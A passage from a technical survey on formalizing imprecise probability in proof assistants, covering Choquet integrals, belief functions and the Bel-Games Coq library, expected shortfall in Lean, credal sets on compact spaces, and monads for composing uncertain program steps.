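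Lower expectations aren't always additive on comonotonic gambles. In the coin example, a bet on "1, 3 or 4" and a bet on 1 alone are comonotonic because the second event lies inside the first. Their lower expectations are 1/2 and 0, but their sum has lower expectation 1.

David Schmeidler proved in 1986 that comonotonic additivity characterizes the Choquet integral. If a functional on gambles is monotone, is additive for comonotonic gambles and gives a sure payoff of 1 the value 1, then it is the Choquet integral for the capacity given by its values on bets on events. With finitely many states the proof is short. Any gamble is its smallest payoff plus a multiple of a bet on each higher level set. These pieces are comonotonic because the level sets are nested, so the functional adds over them. Additivity also determines its value on rational multiples of a bet, and monotonicity extends this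 to real multiples. No proof assistant seems to have this theorem yet, but it is a good early target because its statement needs only the two definitions above and comonotonicity.

### Belief functions and Bel-Games

Belief functions are the easiest two-monotone capacities to work with. Goubault-Larrecq (2007), in *An Introduction to Capacities, Games, and Previsions*, approaches them through unanimity games, the capacities that equal 1 on every event containing some fixed set *B* and 0 on all others. A belief function is a weighted average of these. Every unanimity game is two-monotone, because an event that contains *B* makes the union contain it, and two such events make the intersection contain it as well. The Choquet integral for a unanimity game is the smallest payoff on *B*. If *m*(*B*) is the weight on *B*, then

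$$\int f\,dv = \sum_{B} m(B) \min_{\omega \in B} f(\omega).$$

Ellsberg's urn has weight 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. Consider a gamble that pays 3 on red, 6 on black and 0 on yellow. Its Choquet integral multiplies each set's weight by the lowest payoff in that set, which gives 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1.

*Bel-Games* (Pomeret-Coquot, Fargier and Martin-Dorel, 2023) contains the main formal theory of these objects in Coq. It formalizes belief functions with finite support, along with the structures and solution concepts of game theory, and uses them to generalize Bayesian games. In a Bayesian game, each player has private information, called a type, and a probability distribution describes which types occur together. A Bel game replaces that distribution with a belief function.

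Their main theorem extends one by Howson and Rosenthal, which turns a game with uncertainty into an equivalent game without any. Suppose Bob sees the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn and Ann doesn't. Bob's strategy consists of an action for red, one for black and one for yellow, and three separate players could choose them. If Ann values her prospects by the Choquet integral, her payoff is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,u_{\text{red}} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\min(u_{\text{black}},\, u_{\text{yellow}}),$$

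where each *u* depends on Ann's action and the action of one of the three Bobs. The first term is a small game between Ann and red-Bob, and the second is a small game between Ann, black-Bob and yellow-Bob. Nothing is uncertain any more, and existing algorithms for ordinary games apply. With ordinary probabilities, each small game would involve only one state. The paper that Bel-Games formalizes, Pomeret-Coquot, Fargier and Martin-Dorel (2022), in *Games of Incomplete Information*, proved this for any number of players and analysed the cost of the conversion, which depends on the size of the largest set with nonzero weight. The Coq development contains three different proofs of the extended theorem.

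A theorem of this kind depends on how players update, because each player learns their own type before acting. Dempster's rule, the standard one for belief functions, moves each weight to the part of its set that is still possible and rescales the total to 1. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, proposed another rule to avoid well-known problems with Dempster's. Their rule conditions every distribution in the core and takes the smallest resulting probability for each event.

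The two rules can recommend opposite bets. Suppose the player learns that the ball from Ellsberg's urn isn't yellow. Under Dempster's rule, the weight 2/3 on {black, yellow} moves to black, so red has probability exactly 1/3 and black 2/3. Under Fagin and Halpern's rule, red's probability is (1/3)/(1/3 + *t*), where *t* is the proportion of black balls in the urn. This can be anything from 1/3 to 1, so black's lower probability is 0. An agent following the maximin rule therefore bets on black under Dempster's rule and on red under Fagin and Halpern's. Anyone who reuses a theorem about Bel games should check which updating rule and which way of valuing payoffs it assumes.

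The first releases covered only belief functions, which exclude some two-monotone lower probabilities. For example, suppose an urn holds red, black and yellow balls, and no colour makes up more than half of them. Each single colour has lower probability 0 and each pair has 1/2, which is two-monotone. To reproduce these values, each of the three pairs needs weight 1/2, so the set of all three colours needs weight −1/2 to bring the total to 1. A belief function can't have negative weights, but the formula for the integral still works with them. For a gamble that pays 1, 2 and 3 on red, black and yellow, the pairs contribute 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and the full set contributes −1/2, for a total of 3/2. Computing the integral from level sets gives the same answer. *Package kappalab*, an R package without formal proofs, computes both the weights and the integral for finite capacities, so it can supply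 test values.

Version 2.0.0, from November 2023, extends the games to "several uncertainty theories", including imprecise probabilities, according to the entry *package coq-belgames* (2023) in Rocq's package index. The release's title mentions "non-monotonic capacities", so its notion of capacity may be broader than the usual one, and a user should check whether the definition includes monotonicity. According to the project's README, by Pomeret-Coquot, Martin-Dorel and Fargier, the library has reusable structures for capacities and for mass functions, the usual name for the weights *m*. The README doesn't mention a Choquet integral by name, so a user would need to search the code for a weighted sum of minimum payoffs. If the general level-set definition is missing, it would be a small addition.

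Using the package today takes some maintenance because version 2.0.0 requires a Coq release before 8.19 and a MathComp release before 2.1. No other package in the index depends on it. Pomeret-Coquot notes that MathComp accepted a set of general lemmas from the project. Someone working in Lean would have to rewrite the theory, but the finite definitions are short and the Coq code is available under the MIT licence.

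### Spectral risk measures in MathFin

Lean's MathFin library contains a special kind of Choquet integral under its financial name, *expected shortfall*, which is the average loss over the worst outcomes. Suppose the player has counted 30 balls of each colour but cares only about the worse half of the outcomes. For the 3-6-0 gamble, that half consists of yellow, which has probability 1/3 and pays 0, and half of the red outcomes, which have probability 1/6 and pay 3. The average payoff over this half is (0 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/6)/(1/2) = 1, so the expected shortfall is −1.

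The same number is a Choquet integral. Starting from the ordinary probability *P*, define a new capacity by

$$v(A) = \max(0,\; 2P(A) - 1).$$

"Red or black" has probability 2/3, so its capacity is 1/3. Black has probability 1/3, so its capacity is 0. The integral is 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 0 = 1. Applying an increasing function to a probability in this way is called *distorting* it. For payoffs, a convex distortion always gives a two-monotone capacity. For losses, the signs reverse and the distortion must be concave, as in the section *Concave distortions* of the textbook *Stochastic Finance*.

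A *spectral risk measure* is a weighted average of expected shortfalls that cover different shares of the worst outcomes. According to aggregate's *Distortions and Spectral Risk Measures*, these are the measures that are coherent, additive for comonotonic losses and dependent only on a loss's probability distribution. If any of these requirements is dropped, other measures also qualify. A diagram in lecture slides by Wang shows value-at-risk, a quantile of the loss, as a Choquet integral that isn't coherent, and the expectile as coherent but not a Choquet integral. The two coins are another example of a coherent measure that isn't a Choquet integral.

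*formal-mathfin* lists spectral risk measures among the library's topics, and Coelho reports proofs for expected shortfall that hold for every integrable loss, including losses with infinitely many possible values. One proof shows that expected shortfall is coherent, and another shows that it is a worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions. In the example, the set contains the distributions that give no colour more than twice its counted probability. The worst of them gives yellow 2/3 and red 1/3, and the gamble is again worth 1. Users need to check the sign convention of their release, since an earlier README, *Mathematical finance, formally verified*, states the coherent-risk theorem for positions instead of losses.

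Spectral measures can't represent Ellsberg's urn, whatever distribution and distortion one chooses, because a distorted probability never ranks a less probable event above a more probable one. The urn's lower probability ranks red above black and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow", and no single distribution fits both rankings, as Ellsberg's bets showed. MathFin's spectral measures are useful test cases for a general Choquet integral but can't replace it.

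### From preferences to capacities

Schmeidler also proved, in 1989, which preferences amount to maximizing a Choquet integral of utility. The options are acts that assign a lottery to each state. The central axiom, comonotonic independence, requires that mixing two acts with a third never reverse the preference between them when all three are comonotonic, meaning that they rank the states compatibly. A constant act is comonotonic with every act, so this axiom is stronger than the certainty-independence that Gilboa and Schmeidler used for the maximin rule. If the agent is also averse to uncertainty, the capacity is two-monotone, and the agent follows the maximin rule over the capacity's core.

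*From Axioms to Algorithms* has formalized the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which can be used in a Lean proof. Preferences among constant acts satisfy the theorem's axioms, so it gives the utilities. Each act can then be rewritten as a gamble in units of utility, which turns comonotonic independence into comonotonic additivity, and Schmeidler's 1986 theorem gives the capacity. The 1986 theorem and the translation between acts and gambles still need to be formalized.

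Peter Wakker's 1989 book starts from preferences over acts, without using lotteries. An act is a list of outcomes, one for each state. The book constructs functions *V*₁, …, *V*ₙ such that the person prefers the act with the larger total *V*₁(*x*₁) + … + *V*ₙ(*x*ₙ). Choquet expected utility has this additive form within any group of acts that rank the states in the same order, so an additive representation theorem is a natural first stage.

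Wakker's theorem is now in Lean, but only in conditional form. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, take the hardest part of the construction as a hypothesis, which they reduce to a condition called double cancellation or the hexagon condition. With two states, its version for indifference is:

$$(a,q)\sim(b,p) \;\text{ and }\; (b,r)\sim(c,q) \;\Longrightarrow\; (a,r)\sim(c,p).$$

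Any additive representation guarantees this, because adding the two equations for the totals cancels *V*₁(*b*) and *V*₂(*q*). Lean's axiom check lists only the standard axioms for the theorem, since a hypothesis in its statement isn't an axiom.

Li and colleagues describe their main result as a proof that double cancellation can't be derived from four of the other axioms, but their model doesn't establish this because it satisfies double cancellation. It has an additive representation, and they also prove that every preference with an additive representation satisfies the condition. The model does lack a dense grid of reference outcomes, one ingredient of Wakker's construction. A separate model with three coordinates violates double cancellation, but it establishes only that the condition doesn't follow from independence of single coordinates.

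Much of the surrounding proof is complete, including the construction of a continuous utility function for a suitable ordering. Li and colleagues expect the remaining construction to take months unless someone assumes a stronger condition. Their files also state results about ambiguity aversion in the *smooth model*, which applies a curved function to the expected utility under each possible distribution and then averages the results. These results also take the step from axioms to representation as a hypothesis. So preference axioms of this kind can already be stated in Lean, but Lean doesn't yet have an unconditional theorem deriving a capacity from them.

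### Capacities on infinite spaces

The level-set definition also works for bounded gambles on infinite spaces, provided the capacity is defined on all their level sets. As *r* rises, *v*(*f* ≥ *r*) never increases, so its integral over a bounded range always exists. Two gambles that differ by at most *ε* in every state have Choquet integrals that differ by at most *ε*. Approximating any bounded gamble by gambles with finitely many payoffs is therefore enough to extend Schmeidler's 1986 theorem.

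The Lean projects' definitions of a Choquet capacity exclude the lower probability for the set of all distributions on the natural numbers. The monotone convergence theorem also fails for this lower probability. A bet that pays 1 if the number is at most *n* has Choquet integral 0 for every *n*, but as *n* grows these bets increase towards a sure payoff of 1, whose integral is 1.

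## Extending the theory to infinite spaces

An agent that acts forever has infinitely many possible histories, so the finite envelope theorem doesn't cover it. Much of the proof still works. The axioms for a coherent lower prevision make sense for bounded gambles on any set of states, the acceptable gambles form a closed convex cone, and the Hahn–Banach theorem gives a linear functional that separates any unacceptable gamble from the cone. With finitely many states, that functional is a list of coefficients, and dividing them by their total gives a probability distribution. But the functional may not correspond to any measure when there are infinitely many states.

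### Probability that escapes to infinity

Measures in the main proof libraries are *countably additive*, meaning that the probability of the union of an infinite sequence of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. A functional from the Hahn–Banach theorem, once scaled, is guaranteed to be additive only for finitely many disjoint events. Miranda therefore states the general envelope theorem for sets of *linear previsions*, which are expectations under finitely additive probabilities.

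The gap between the two kinds of additivity matters even on the natural numbers. Define

$$L(f) = \liminf_{n \to \infty} f(n).$$

*L*(*f*) is the buying price of someone who is sure the unknown number is larger than any number anyone names. If the payoffs converge, *L*(*f*) is their limit. If they alternate between 0 and 1, *L*(*f*) is 0.

*L* is coherent because it is a pointwise limit of coherent lower previsions, and such limits are always coherent. For each *n*, the infimum of the payoffs from *n* onwards is the lower expectation of *f* over all distributions on the numbers from *n* up. These lower expectations converge to *L*(*f*) as *n* grows.

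But no countably additive probability gives every gamble *f* an expected value of at least *L*(*f*). A bet that the number is greater than *n* pays 1 on all but finitely many numbers, so *L* assigns it the value 1. A distribution that met this bound for every *n* would have to give each individual number probability 0. By countable additivity, the whole set of natural numbers would then have probability 0 instead of 1. The credal set that the finite proof constructs is therefore empty if it may contain only measures, and in Lean the infimum over it would be 0 for every gamble.

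Finitely additive probabilities with the required property exist, but proving this requires a form of the axiom of choice, and nobody can write one down explicitly. A library could use them, but it would lose most of Mathlib's existing work on probability. For example, the kernels that Degenne describes are functions into the set of countably additive measures.

Another option is to keep all bounded gambles and add an axiom that whenever a growing sequence of events has the whole space as its union, their lower probabilities rise to 1. Any finitely additive probability that dominates *L* then gives those events probabilities that also rise to 1, so it is countably additive. The axiom excludes the liminf example, but it also excludes complete ignorance about a natural number, under which "at most *n*" has lower probability 0 for every *n*.

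### Compact spaces and continuous gambles

Infra-Bayesian theorists avoid the problem by pricing only continuous gambles on a *compact* metric space of states. A metric space is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. Infinite histories built from finitely many actions and observations form such a space.

The finite proof then needs one extra step, the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem. Let *f* be a continuous gamble and *a* a number above *L*(*f*). Separation gives a linear functional *φ* on the continuous gambles that is negative on *f* − *a* and nonnegative on every acceptable gamble. Since *φ*(*g*) is at most *φ*(1) times the largest absolute value of *g*, *φ*(1) must be positive, and we can divide *φ* by it so that *φ*(1) = 1. The theorem then gives a probability measure whose expectation is *φ*.

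Compactness restores countable additivity because of Dini's theorem. If a sequence of continuous gambles on a compact space decreases to 0 at every point, their largest payoffs also shrink to 0, and so do their values under *φ*. This argument fails on the natural numbers, where a bet that pays 1 on every number greater than *n* decreases to 0 at each number as *n* grows, but its largest payoff is always 1.

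Adding a point ∞ makes the natural numbers compact if the distance between *m* and *n* is |1/(*m* + 1) − 1/(*n* + 1)| and the distance from *n* to ∞ is 1/(*n* + 1). A gamble is continuous on this space exactly when its payoffs *f*(*n*) converge to *f*(∞). For these gambles *L*(*f*) = *f*(∞), which is the expected value when all the probability that had escaped to infinity is placed at the point ∞.

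The new point also helps with complete ignorance. A gamble that pays 1/(*n* + 1) has lower expectation 0 over all distributions on the natural numbers, but only the point mass at ∞ gives it an expected value of 0.

This repair changes the belief. On all bounded gambles, *L* was imprecise, and the alternating gamble had lower expectation 0 and upper expectation 1. The repair drops that gamble because it isn't continuous on the enlarged space, and *L* is an ordinary expectation on the gambles that remain. Someone who needs the alternating gamble can use a much larger compact space, the Stone–Čech compactification, to which every bounded gamble on the natural numbers extends continuously. There, *L* is the lower expectation over all regular probability measures on the added points. But the Stone–Čech compactification isn't metrizable, so infra-Bayesian theorems about compact metric spaces don't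 apply to it.

The restriction to continuous gambles permits an agent's discounted total reward, since rewards far in the future hardly affect it. The restriction rules out long-run average reward, because two histories can agree for any finite number of steps and still have different averages. Similarly, a bet on seeing a red ball within the first hundred draws is continuous, but a bet on ever seeing one is not. The measures in a credal set still give discontinuous bets like this one expected values, so a project can define their lower expectations, but the set may contain no worst distribution.

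### What the libraries have

Mathlib now has nearly all the analysis that this route needs.

| Tool | Use | Status in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn–Banach separation | Finds a functional for each unacceptable gamble | In Mathlib |
| Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem | Turns the functional into a measure | In Mathlib |
| Weak compactness of probability measures | Guarantees a worst distribution | In Mathlib |
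| Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric | Measures distance between distributions | In a separate project |
| Hausdorff metric | Measures distance between credal sets | In Mathlib |
| Krein–Milman theorem | Finds a worst distribution among the extreme points | In Mathlib |
| Sion's minimax theorem | Swaps a minimum and a maximum | In Mathlib |

Mathlib's *Riesz–Markov–Kakutani representation theorem for real-linear functionals* covers continuous functions with compact support on any locally compact Hausdorff space. Every continuous function on a compact space has compact support, so applying the theorem there takes only a conversion between Lean types. The theorem matches positive functionals one-to-one with *regular* measures, which can be approximated from inside by compact sets and from outside by open sets. On a compact metric space, every finite measure is regular. Without a metric, two different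 measures can give every continuous gamble the same expected value, and a library's designers would have to decide whether to count them as the same belief. Isabelle's Archive also has the theorem for complex-valued functions, in *Riesz Representation*.

Prokhorov's theorem was missing from Mathlib when Hirata compared the libraries. Mathlib now includes it in *Prokhorov theorem*, along with the simpler result that the probability measures on a compact space form a compact space. Compactness here is with respect to *weak* convergence, which means that the expected value of every continuous gamble converges. A closed credal set on a compact space is therefore compact, and for each continuous gamble, some distribution in the set attains the lower expectation.

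Prokhorov's theorem also offers a way to work on spaces that aren't compact, such as the real line. It applies to *tight* sets of distributions, meaning that for every *ε* > 0, some compact set has probability at least 1 − *ε* under every distribution in the set. The set of all distributions on the natural numbers isn't tight, so this approach again excludes complete ignorance. Hirata's *Prokhorov's Theorem*, written for Isabelle, also proves a converse, that on a complete separable metric space, a set of measures with compact closure must be tight.

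It is less clear which of these tools are available in Rocq. MathComp-Analysis has the measures and integrals, but anyone planning to use it would first need to check for each of the other theorems.

### Distances between beliefs

The Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, also called Wasserstein-1, is the main gap. It is the largest difference that two distributions can make to the expected value of a gamble whose payoffs never differ by more than the distance between the states:

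$$W_1(p, q) = \sup_{|f(x) - f(y)| \le d(x, y)} \big( E_p(f) - E_q(f) \big).$$

The distance between point masses at *n* and ∞ is 1/(*n* + 1), so the point masses at *n* converge to the one at ∞ as *n* grows. An equivalent definition of the distance between *p* and *q* is the smallest expected distance between the two coordinates over all *couplings*, the joint distributions with marginals *p* and *q*. On a compact space, the couplings form a credal set, so this minimum is a lower expectation.

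Mathlib has no dedicated definitions for couplings or their costs, according to Morrison's *Monge–Kantorovich existence theorem*. The page asks for automated provers to prove that some coupling reaches the minimum cost. ByteDance's Seed Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle solved this problem on 2 June 2026, and a third system solved it the next day.

*A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (Miller, 2026) describes a Lean project that needed the metric for a theorem about large systems of particles. Miller directed an AI agent that wrote the proofs. The hardest part was showing that the two definitions agree. After Miller abandoned two approaches, the agent proved the case of finitely supported distributions using Farkas's lemma, a finite separation theorem in Mathlib. The optimal-transport code makes up 49 of the project's 299 declarations and compiles with Mathlib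 alone, so an infra-Bayesian project could reuse it without importing any of the physics code.

Miller's project doesn't prove that convergence in this metric is equivalent to weak convergence, a fact that infra-Bayesian continuity proofs use. On a compact metric space the proof is fairly short. Convergence in the metric implies weak convergence because gambles with bounded slope approximate every continuous gamble. The converse holds because the gambles in the formula form a compact set once each is shifted to pay 0 at some fixed state, so weak convergence is uniform over them. Mathlib's Lévy–Prokhorov metric would also work for proofs that need only the topology.

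An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns a credal set to each policy, so continuity also requires a distance between sets. The Hausdorff distance between *C* and *D* is the smallest *r* such that every point of each set is within *r* of the other set. Mathlib's *Closed subsets* defines this distance and proves that the closed subsets of a compact space form a compact space. A user would still have to prove that limits of convex sets are convex. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies credal sets on a compact metric space with this distance. It also characterizes the countable sequences of numbers that represent credal sets and gives a formula for recovering a set from its sequence.

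With the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric on distributions, the Hausdorff distance between credal sets has a simple form:

$$d_H(C, D) = \sup_{|f(x) - f(y)| \le d(x, y)} \big| \underline{E}_C(f) - \underline{E}_D(f) \big|.$$

A formalizer could therefore measure the distance between two beliefs from their lower expectations alone. The right side is at most the left because, if every distribution in each set is within *r* of the other set, the two lower expectations of any gamble in the formula differ by at most *r*. The reverse inequality needs a minimax theorem, because the distance from a distribution *p* to *D* is a minimum over *D* of a supremum over gambles, and the proof has to swap the two.

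Mathlib's *Formalization of Sion's version of the von Neumann minimax theorem* proves that the infimum and supremum can be swapped when one variable ranges over a nonempty compact convex set and the other over a convex set. The function must be lower semicontinuous and quasiconvex in the first variable, and upper semicontinuous and quasiconcave in the second. Expected value satisfies both conditions because it is linear in the distribution and in the gamble.

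The same theorem explains why mixing helps on Ellsberg's urn. A player who knew *t* could always get at least 3 by choosing either the 3-6-0 gamble or its mirror image. By the theorem, a player who doesn't know *t* can therefore guarantee at least 3 with some mixture of the two.

Mathlib could have had Sion's theorem earlier, because Antoine Chambert-Loir and Anatole Dedecker had already finished a Lean proof in a separate repository. Alex Meiburg learned of it only after announcing another Lean proof in September 2025, having searched a few months before without finding it (Meiburg, Chambert-Loir and colleagues, 2025, *Sion's Minimax*).

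These results are hard to combine in practice because Sion's theorem in Mathlib applies to subsets of real vector spaces, but Mathlib's measures take only nonnegative values and so don't form one. *The Krein-Milman theorem* in Mathlib, which uses Hahn–Banach separation in its proof, has the same problem. One solution is to represent distributions as positive linear functionals on the continuous gambles. These functionals lie in a real vector space, and the Riesz theorem gives the corresponding measure whenever a proof needs one.

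### A domain-theoretic alternative

Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026), in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*, start from what an observer could confirm. They use domain theory, which computer scientists developed to describe computation with partial information. An event is a pair of disjoint open sets. The first contains states where the event definitely happens, and the second contains states where it definitely doesn't. The event's probability is an interval from the probability of the first set to 1 minus the probability of the second.

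In one of their examples, a quantity is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A sensor always reads "high" if the quantity is above 0.6, never if it is between 0.1 and 0.6, and possibly if it is below 0.1. The probability of a high reading is therefore between 0.4 and 0.5. The quantity is definitely critical between 0.8 and 0.85, and definitely not critical below 0.7 or above 0.95. Their formula gives bounds of 0.1 and 0.7 on the probability that the quantity is critical given a high reading. These bounds are valid, but the upper one is loose. The probability that the quantity is critical and the reading is high is at most 0.25, and the probability of a high reading is at least 0.4, so the true maximum is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625.

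The framework covers some spaces that aren't compact, including the natural numbers and the real line. It also supports computation, because rational lower bounds on the probabilities of countably many open sets completely describe each distribution. By contrast, the compactness argument in Mathlib proves that a worst distribution exists but doesn't give a way to find it.

The restriction to open sets can give a wide interval for an event whose probability is known exactly. For example, on the natural numbers with the point ∞ added, the point mass at ∞ gives the event "the number is finite" probability 0. The finite numbers form an open set, but every open set that contains ∞ also contains finite numbers, so no observation of limited precision could confirm that the number is infinite. The second set in the pair therefore has to be empty, and the interval is 0 to 1.

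Edalat and colleagues also require a compact metric space for credal sets. Their map from credal sets to intervals gives bounds for events, but an infra-Bayesian project would still have to add lower expectations for gambles. The approach would suit computing with imprecise beliefs, but someone checking existing infra-Bayesian proofs would have to translate them first.

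## Combining uncertain steps in sequence

An agent acts, observes the result and acts again, so theorems about it need a rule for chaining one uncertain step to the next. Mathlib's Markov kernels provide that rule for ordinary probability. If each state leads to a credal set instead of a single distribution, the rule must also specify whether the unknown part of one step can depend on the result of another. Computer scientists have worked on this since the 1990s, because a program can make some choices at random and leave others to an unpredictable user, scheduler or attacker.

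### Composing credal sets

Let *S* be a credal set for the result of one step, and let *f*(*x*) be the credal set for the step that follows result *x*. The *convex powerset* construction composes them by allowing every selection. One picks any distribution *μ* from *S*, picks a distribution *νₓ* from *f*(*x*) separately for each *x*, and averages:

$$f^{\dagger}(S) = \Big\{ \sum_x \mu(x)\,\nu_x \;:\; \mu \in S,\ \nu_x \in f(x) \text{ for every } x \Big\}.$$

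Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues explain in *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) that the sets must be convex for composition to be associative, meaning that the grouping of three or more steps doesn't matter. For example, suppose a program flips a fair coin, throws the result away, and then shows heads or tails in some unknown way. Let the set for the last step contain only "certainly heads" and "certainly tails". If we group the first two steps together, the final set has just those two distributions. If we group the last two, it also has an even mixture, because the program can show heads after one result of the coin and tails after the other. A convex set already contains this mixture. With convex sets, composition is associative, and together with a step that does nothing it forms what computer scientists call a *monad*.

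Lower expectations of composed steps follow a simple formula. For a gamble *g* on the final result, let *h*(*x*) be the lower expectation of *g* over *f*(*x*). Then

$$\underline{E}_{f^{\dagger}(S)}(g) = \underline{E}_{S}(h).$$

For every selection, the expected value of *g* is at least the sum of *μ*(*x*)*h*(*x*) over *x*, which is at least the lower expectation of *h*. Choosing the worst *νₓ* for each *x*, and then the worst *μ*, gives equality. With finitely many states, a formal proof needs little more than finite sums and the existence of these minima.

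### A fair coin and a hidden coin

Zilberstein and colleagues illustrate the construction with a guessing game. One player flips a fair coin. An opponent sets a second, hidden coin to heads or tails by an unknown method. A bet pays 1 if the two coins match.

If the fair coin comes first, then after either result the credal set for the hidden coin includes a distribution that guarantees a mismatch. So *h* is 0 everywhere, and the bet has a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of 1. If the hidden coin comes first, the fair coin matches it with probability 1/2 however the opponent has set it, so the bet's lower and upper expectations are both 1/2.

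Independent steps with ordinary probabilities are *commutative*, meaning they give the same joint distribution in either order. The convex powerset isn't commutative, because it always lets a later unknown depend on earlier results. This is right if an opponent sees the fair coin before acting, but too pessimistic if the hidden coin is already in a sealed box and the steps are just written down in that order.

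### Naming the unknowns

In *Compositional Imprecise Probability*, Liell-Cock and Staton (2025) look for a way to compose steps without this dependence on order. They mention infra-Bayesianism among the uses of imprecise probability. In their main example, a program flips a fair coin. After heads it returns red or green, and after tails it returns red or blue. An unknown choice decides whether it returns red.

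If a single choice covers both heads and tails, with probability *p* of red, then green and blue each have probability (1 − *p*)/2. A gamble that pays 10 on green, −10 on blue and 0 on red then has expected value 0. If there are separate choices, with probability *p* of red after heads and *q* after tails, the gamble's expected value is 5(*q* − *p*), which runs from −5 to 5. The convex powerset gives the larger set whenever the unknown choice comes after the coin flip, even if the modeller meant a single choice.

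Simply requiring commutativity would make things worse. Write *t* + *u* for a program that flips a fair coin and runs *t* or *u*, and *t* ⊕ *u* for one that runs *t* or *u* by an unknown choice. Liell-Cock and Staton recall a short argument that the two would be the same:

$$\begin{aligned}
t \oplus u &= (t \oplus u) + (t \oplus u) \\
&= (t \oplus u) + (u \oplus t) \\
&= (t + u) \oplus (u + t) \\
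&= (t + u) \oplus (t + u) \\
&= t + u.
\end{aligned}$$

The top and bottom lines use the fact that choosing between two copies of a program changes nothing. Swapping *t* and *u* inside an unknown choice gives the next line, commutativity gives the middle one, and swapping the sides of the fair coin gives the one after that. So an unknown choice that obeyed all these laws would be a fair coin. The argument doesn't apply to the convex powerset, because it isn't commutative. Liell-Cock and Staton point out that this failure of commutativity apparently contradicts a lemma published in 2008. A machine-checked proof would expose this kind of mistake.

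Their remedy is to name the unknown choices. A program with a set of names *A* becomes a function that takes a true-or-false setting of every name and returns one ordinary distribution:

$$T_A(X) = \big(\{\text{true}, \text{false}\}^A \to D(X)\big),$$

where *D*(*X*) is the set of distributions on *X*. Mixing the distributions for all the settings recovers a credal set. Each program carries its set of names as a label, or *grade*, and composing two programs combines their labels, so the structure is a *graded monad*. The argument above now fails at its second line. Swapping *t* and *u* reverses the meaning of "true" for the name, and since both halves of the program use the same name, reversing it in only one half produces a different program.

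If the hidden coin has a single name, the matching bet is worth 1/2 in either order. To model an opponent who looks first, the modeller uses one name for the hidden coin after heads and another after tails, which makes the lower expectation 0 again.

Liell-Cock and Staton prove that the credal set of a composed program is contained in the one the convex powerset gives, so the bounds are at least as tight. They also prove that treating any more programs as equal in their model would either conflate different credal sets or break one of the laws of composition. Both proofs are on paper and cover finite sets of outcomes and credal sets with finitely many extreme points. Programs that loop and make an unbounded number of unknown choices are future work.

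*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents IMP, a Haskell library of about 1,200 lines, and demonstrates it on a robot that makes two moves and needs both to succeed to cross a road. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Reaching the far side is worth 10, ending in the middle is worth −10, and staying at the start is worth 0. If the two moves have separate names, the worst case is a success rate of 0.6 for both, and the expected score is −1.2. Under the convex powerset, the success rate of the second move can depend on the result of the first. In the worst case, it is 0.6 if the first move succeeded and 0.9 if it failed, because a successful second move then leaves the robot in the middle. The expected score falls to −2.4. This lower score is correct only if something in the environment can react to where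 the robot is.

Haskell's compiler rejects an IMP program that reuses a name for two steps in sequence, which prevents accidental correlations. IMP finds exact bounds by trying every setting of the names, so the work doubles with each new name. It also offers gradient descent, which can miss the true minimum, and interval arithmetic, which is fast but can give loose bounds.

IMP could supply test values for a formal library, but it proves nothing, so those values would need checking. The paper documenting IMP reports a worst expected score of 4.5 for a more complicated robot. At the setting the paper gives for that score, the robot crosses with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so its expected score can't exceed 4. The paper's payoffs give an expected score of −1 at that setting, and −2.5 if both moves have a 0.5 chance of going forwards and no chance of going backwards.

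### Expectation transformers

People who verify probabilistic programs often work with expected values directly and leave the sets of distributions in the background. An *expectation transformer* takes a nonnegative payoff *X* on a program's final states and returns a value for each starting state. The usual notation is wp, for "weakest preexpectation". If the open choices go as badly as possible, these are the main rules:

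| Program | Value of the payoff *X* |
|---|---|
| Run *C*, then *D* | wp[*C*](wp[*D*](*X*)) |
| Run *C* with probability *p*, otherwise *D* | *p* · wp[*C*](*X*) + (1 − *p*) · wp[*D*](*X*) |
| Run *C* or *D*, an open choice | The smaller of wp[*C*](*X*) and wp[*D*](*X*) |

Ellsberg's urn is a small program of this kind. The ball is red with probability 1/3, and otherwise an open choice makes it black or yellow. For the 3-6-0 gamble, the rules give 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × min(6, 0) = 1, which is the urn's lower expectation.

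For every program *C* without loops, wp[*C*](*X*) at a given starting state is the lower expectation of *X* over the credal set of possible final distributions. The proof is by induction. A probabilistic choice averages two credal sets, and an open choice takes all mixtures of them, so the lower expectations combine as in the table. The rule for sequences is the formula for composed steps.

A program with loops may never finish. The transformer assigns that outcome a payoff of 0, which breaks one of the axioms for lower previsions, accepting sure gains. For example, an endless loop gives every payoff the value 0, even one that pays 5 in every final state. The transformer still satisfies positive homogeneity and superlinearity. If the program finishes with probability 1 however the open choices are made, the transformer also satisfies the sure-gains axiom and is a coherent lower prevision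 on nonnegative gambles. A gamble with losses can then be evaluated by adding a constant *a* that makes it nonnegative, applying the transformer, and subtracting *a*. For the endless loop, this method would give −*a*, so the answer would depend on the constant chosen.

### Zilberstein's library

Zilberstein's Lean library defines the convex powerset and proves that it is a monad. Reservoir's *Lean Formalization of the Convex Powerdomain* says the sets must be nonempty, convex, closed and *up-closed*. The library also gives the sets an order in which every growing sequence has a least upper bound, which program semantics uses to define loops. It depends on Mathlib and is very new. Reservoir's *convex-powerset* (2026) shows three releases, from 30 June to 6 August 2026.

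Up-closure deals with programs that may not finish. The paper that the library follows adds an outcome, ⊥, for never finishing. If a distribution in the set gives ⊥ some probability, the set must also contain every distribution obtained by moving some or all of that probability to ordinary states. A program that never finishes therefore has the same set as a program about which nothing is known. If a payoff is nonnegative and is 0 at ⊥, up-closure doesn't change its lower expectation, because moving probability away from ⊥ can't reduce the expected value. But up-closure can raise the upper expectation, which for a program that never finishes goes from 0 to the payoff's largest value.

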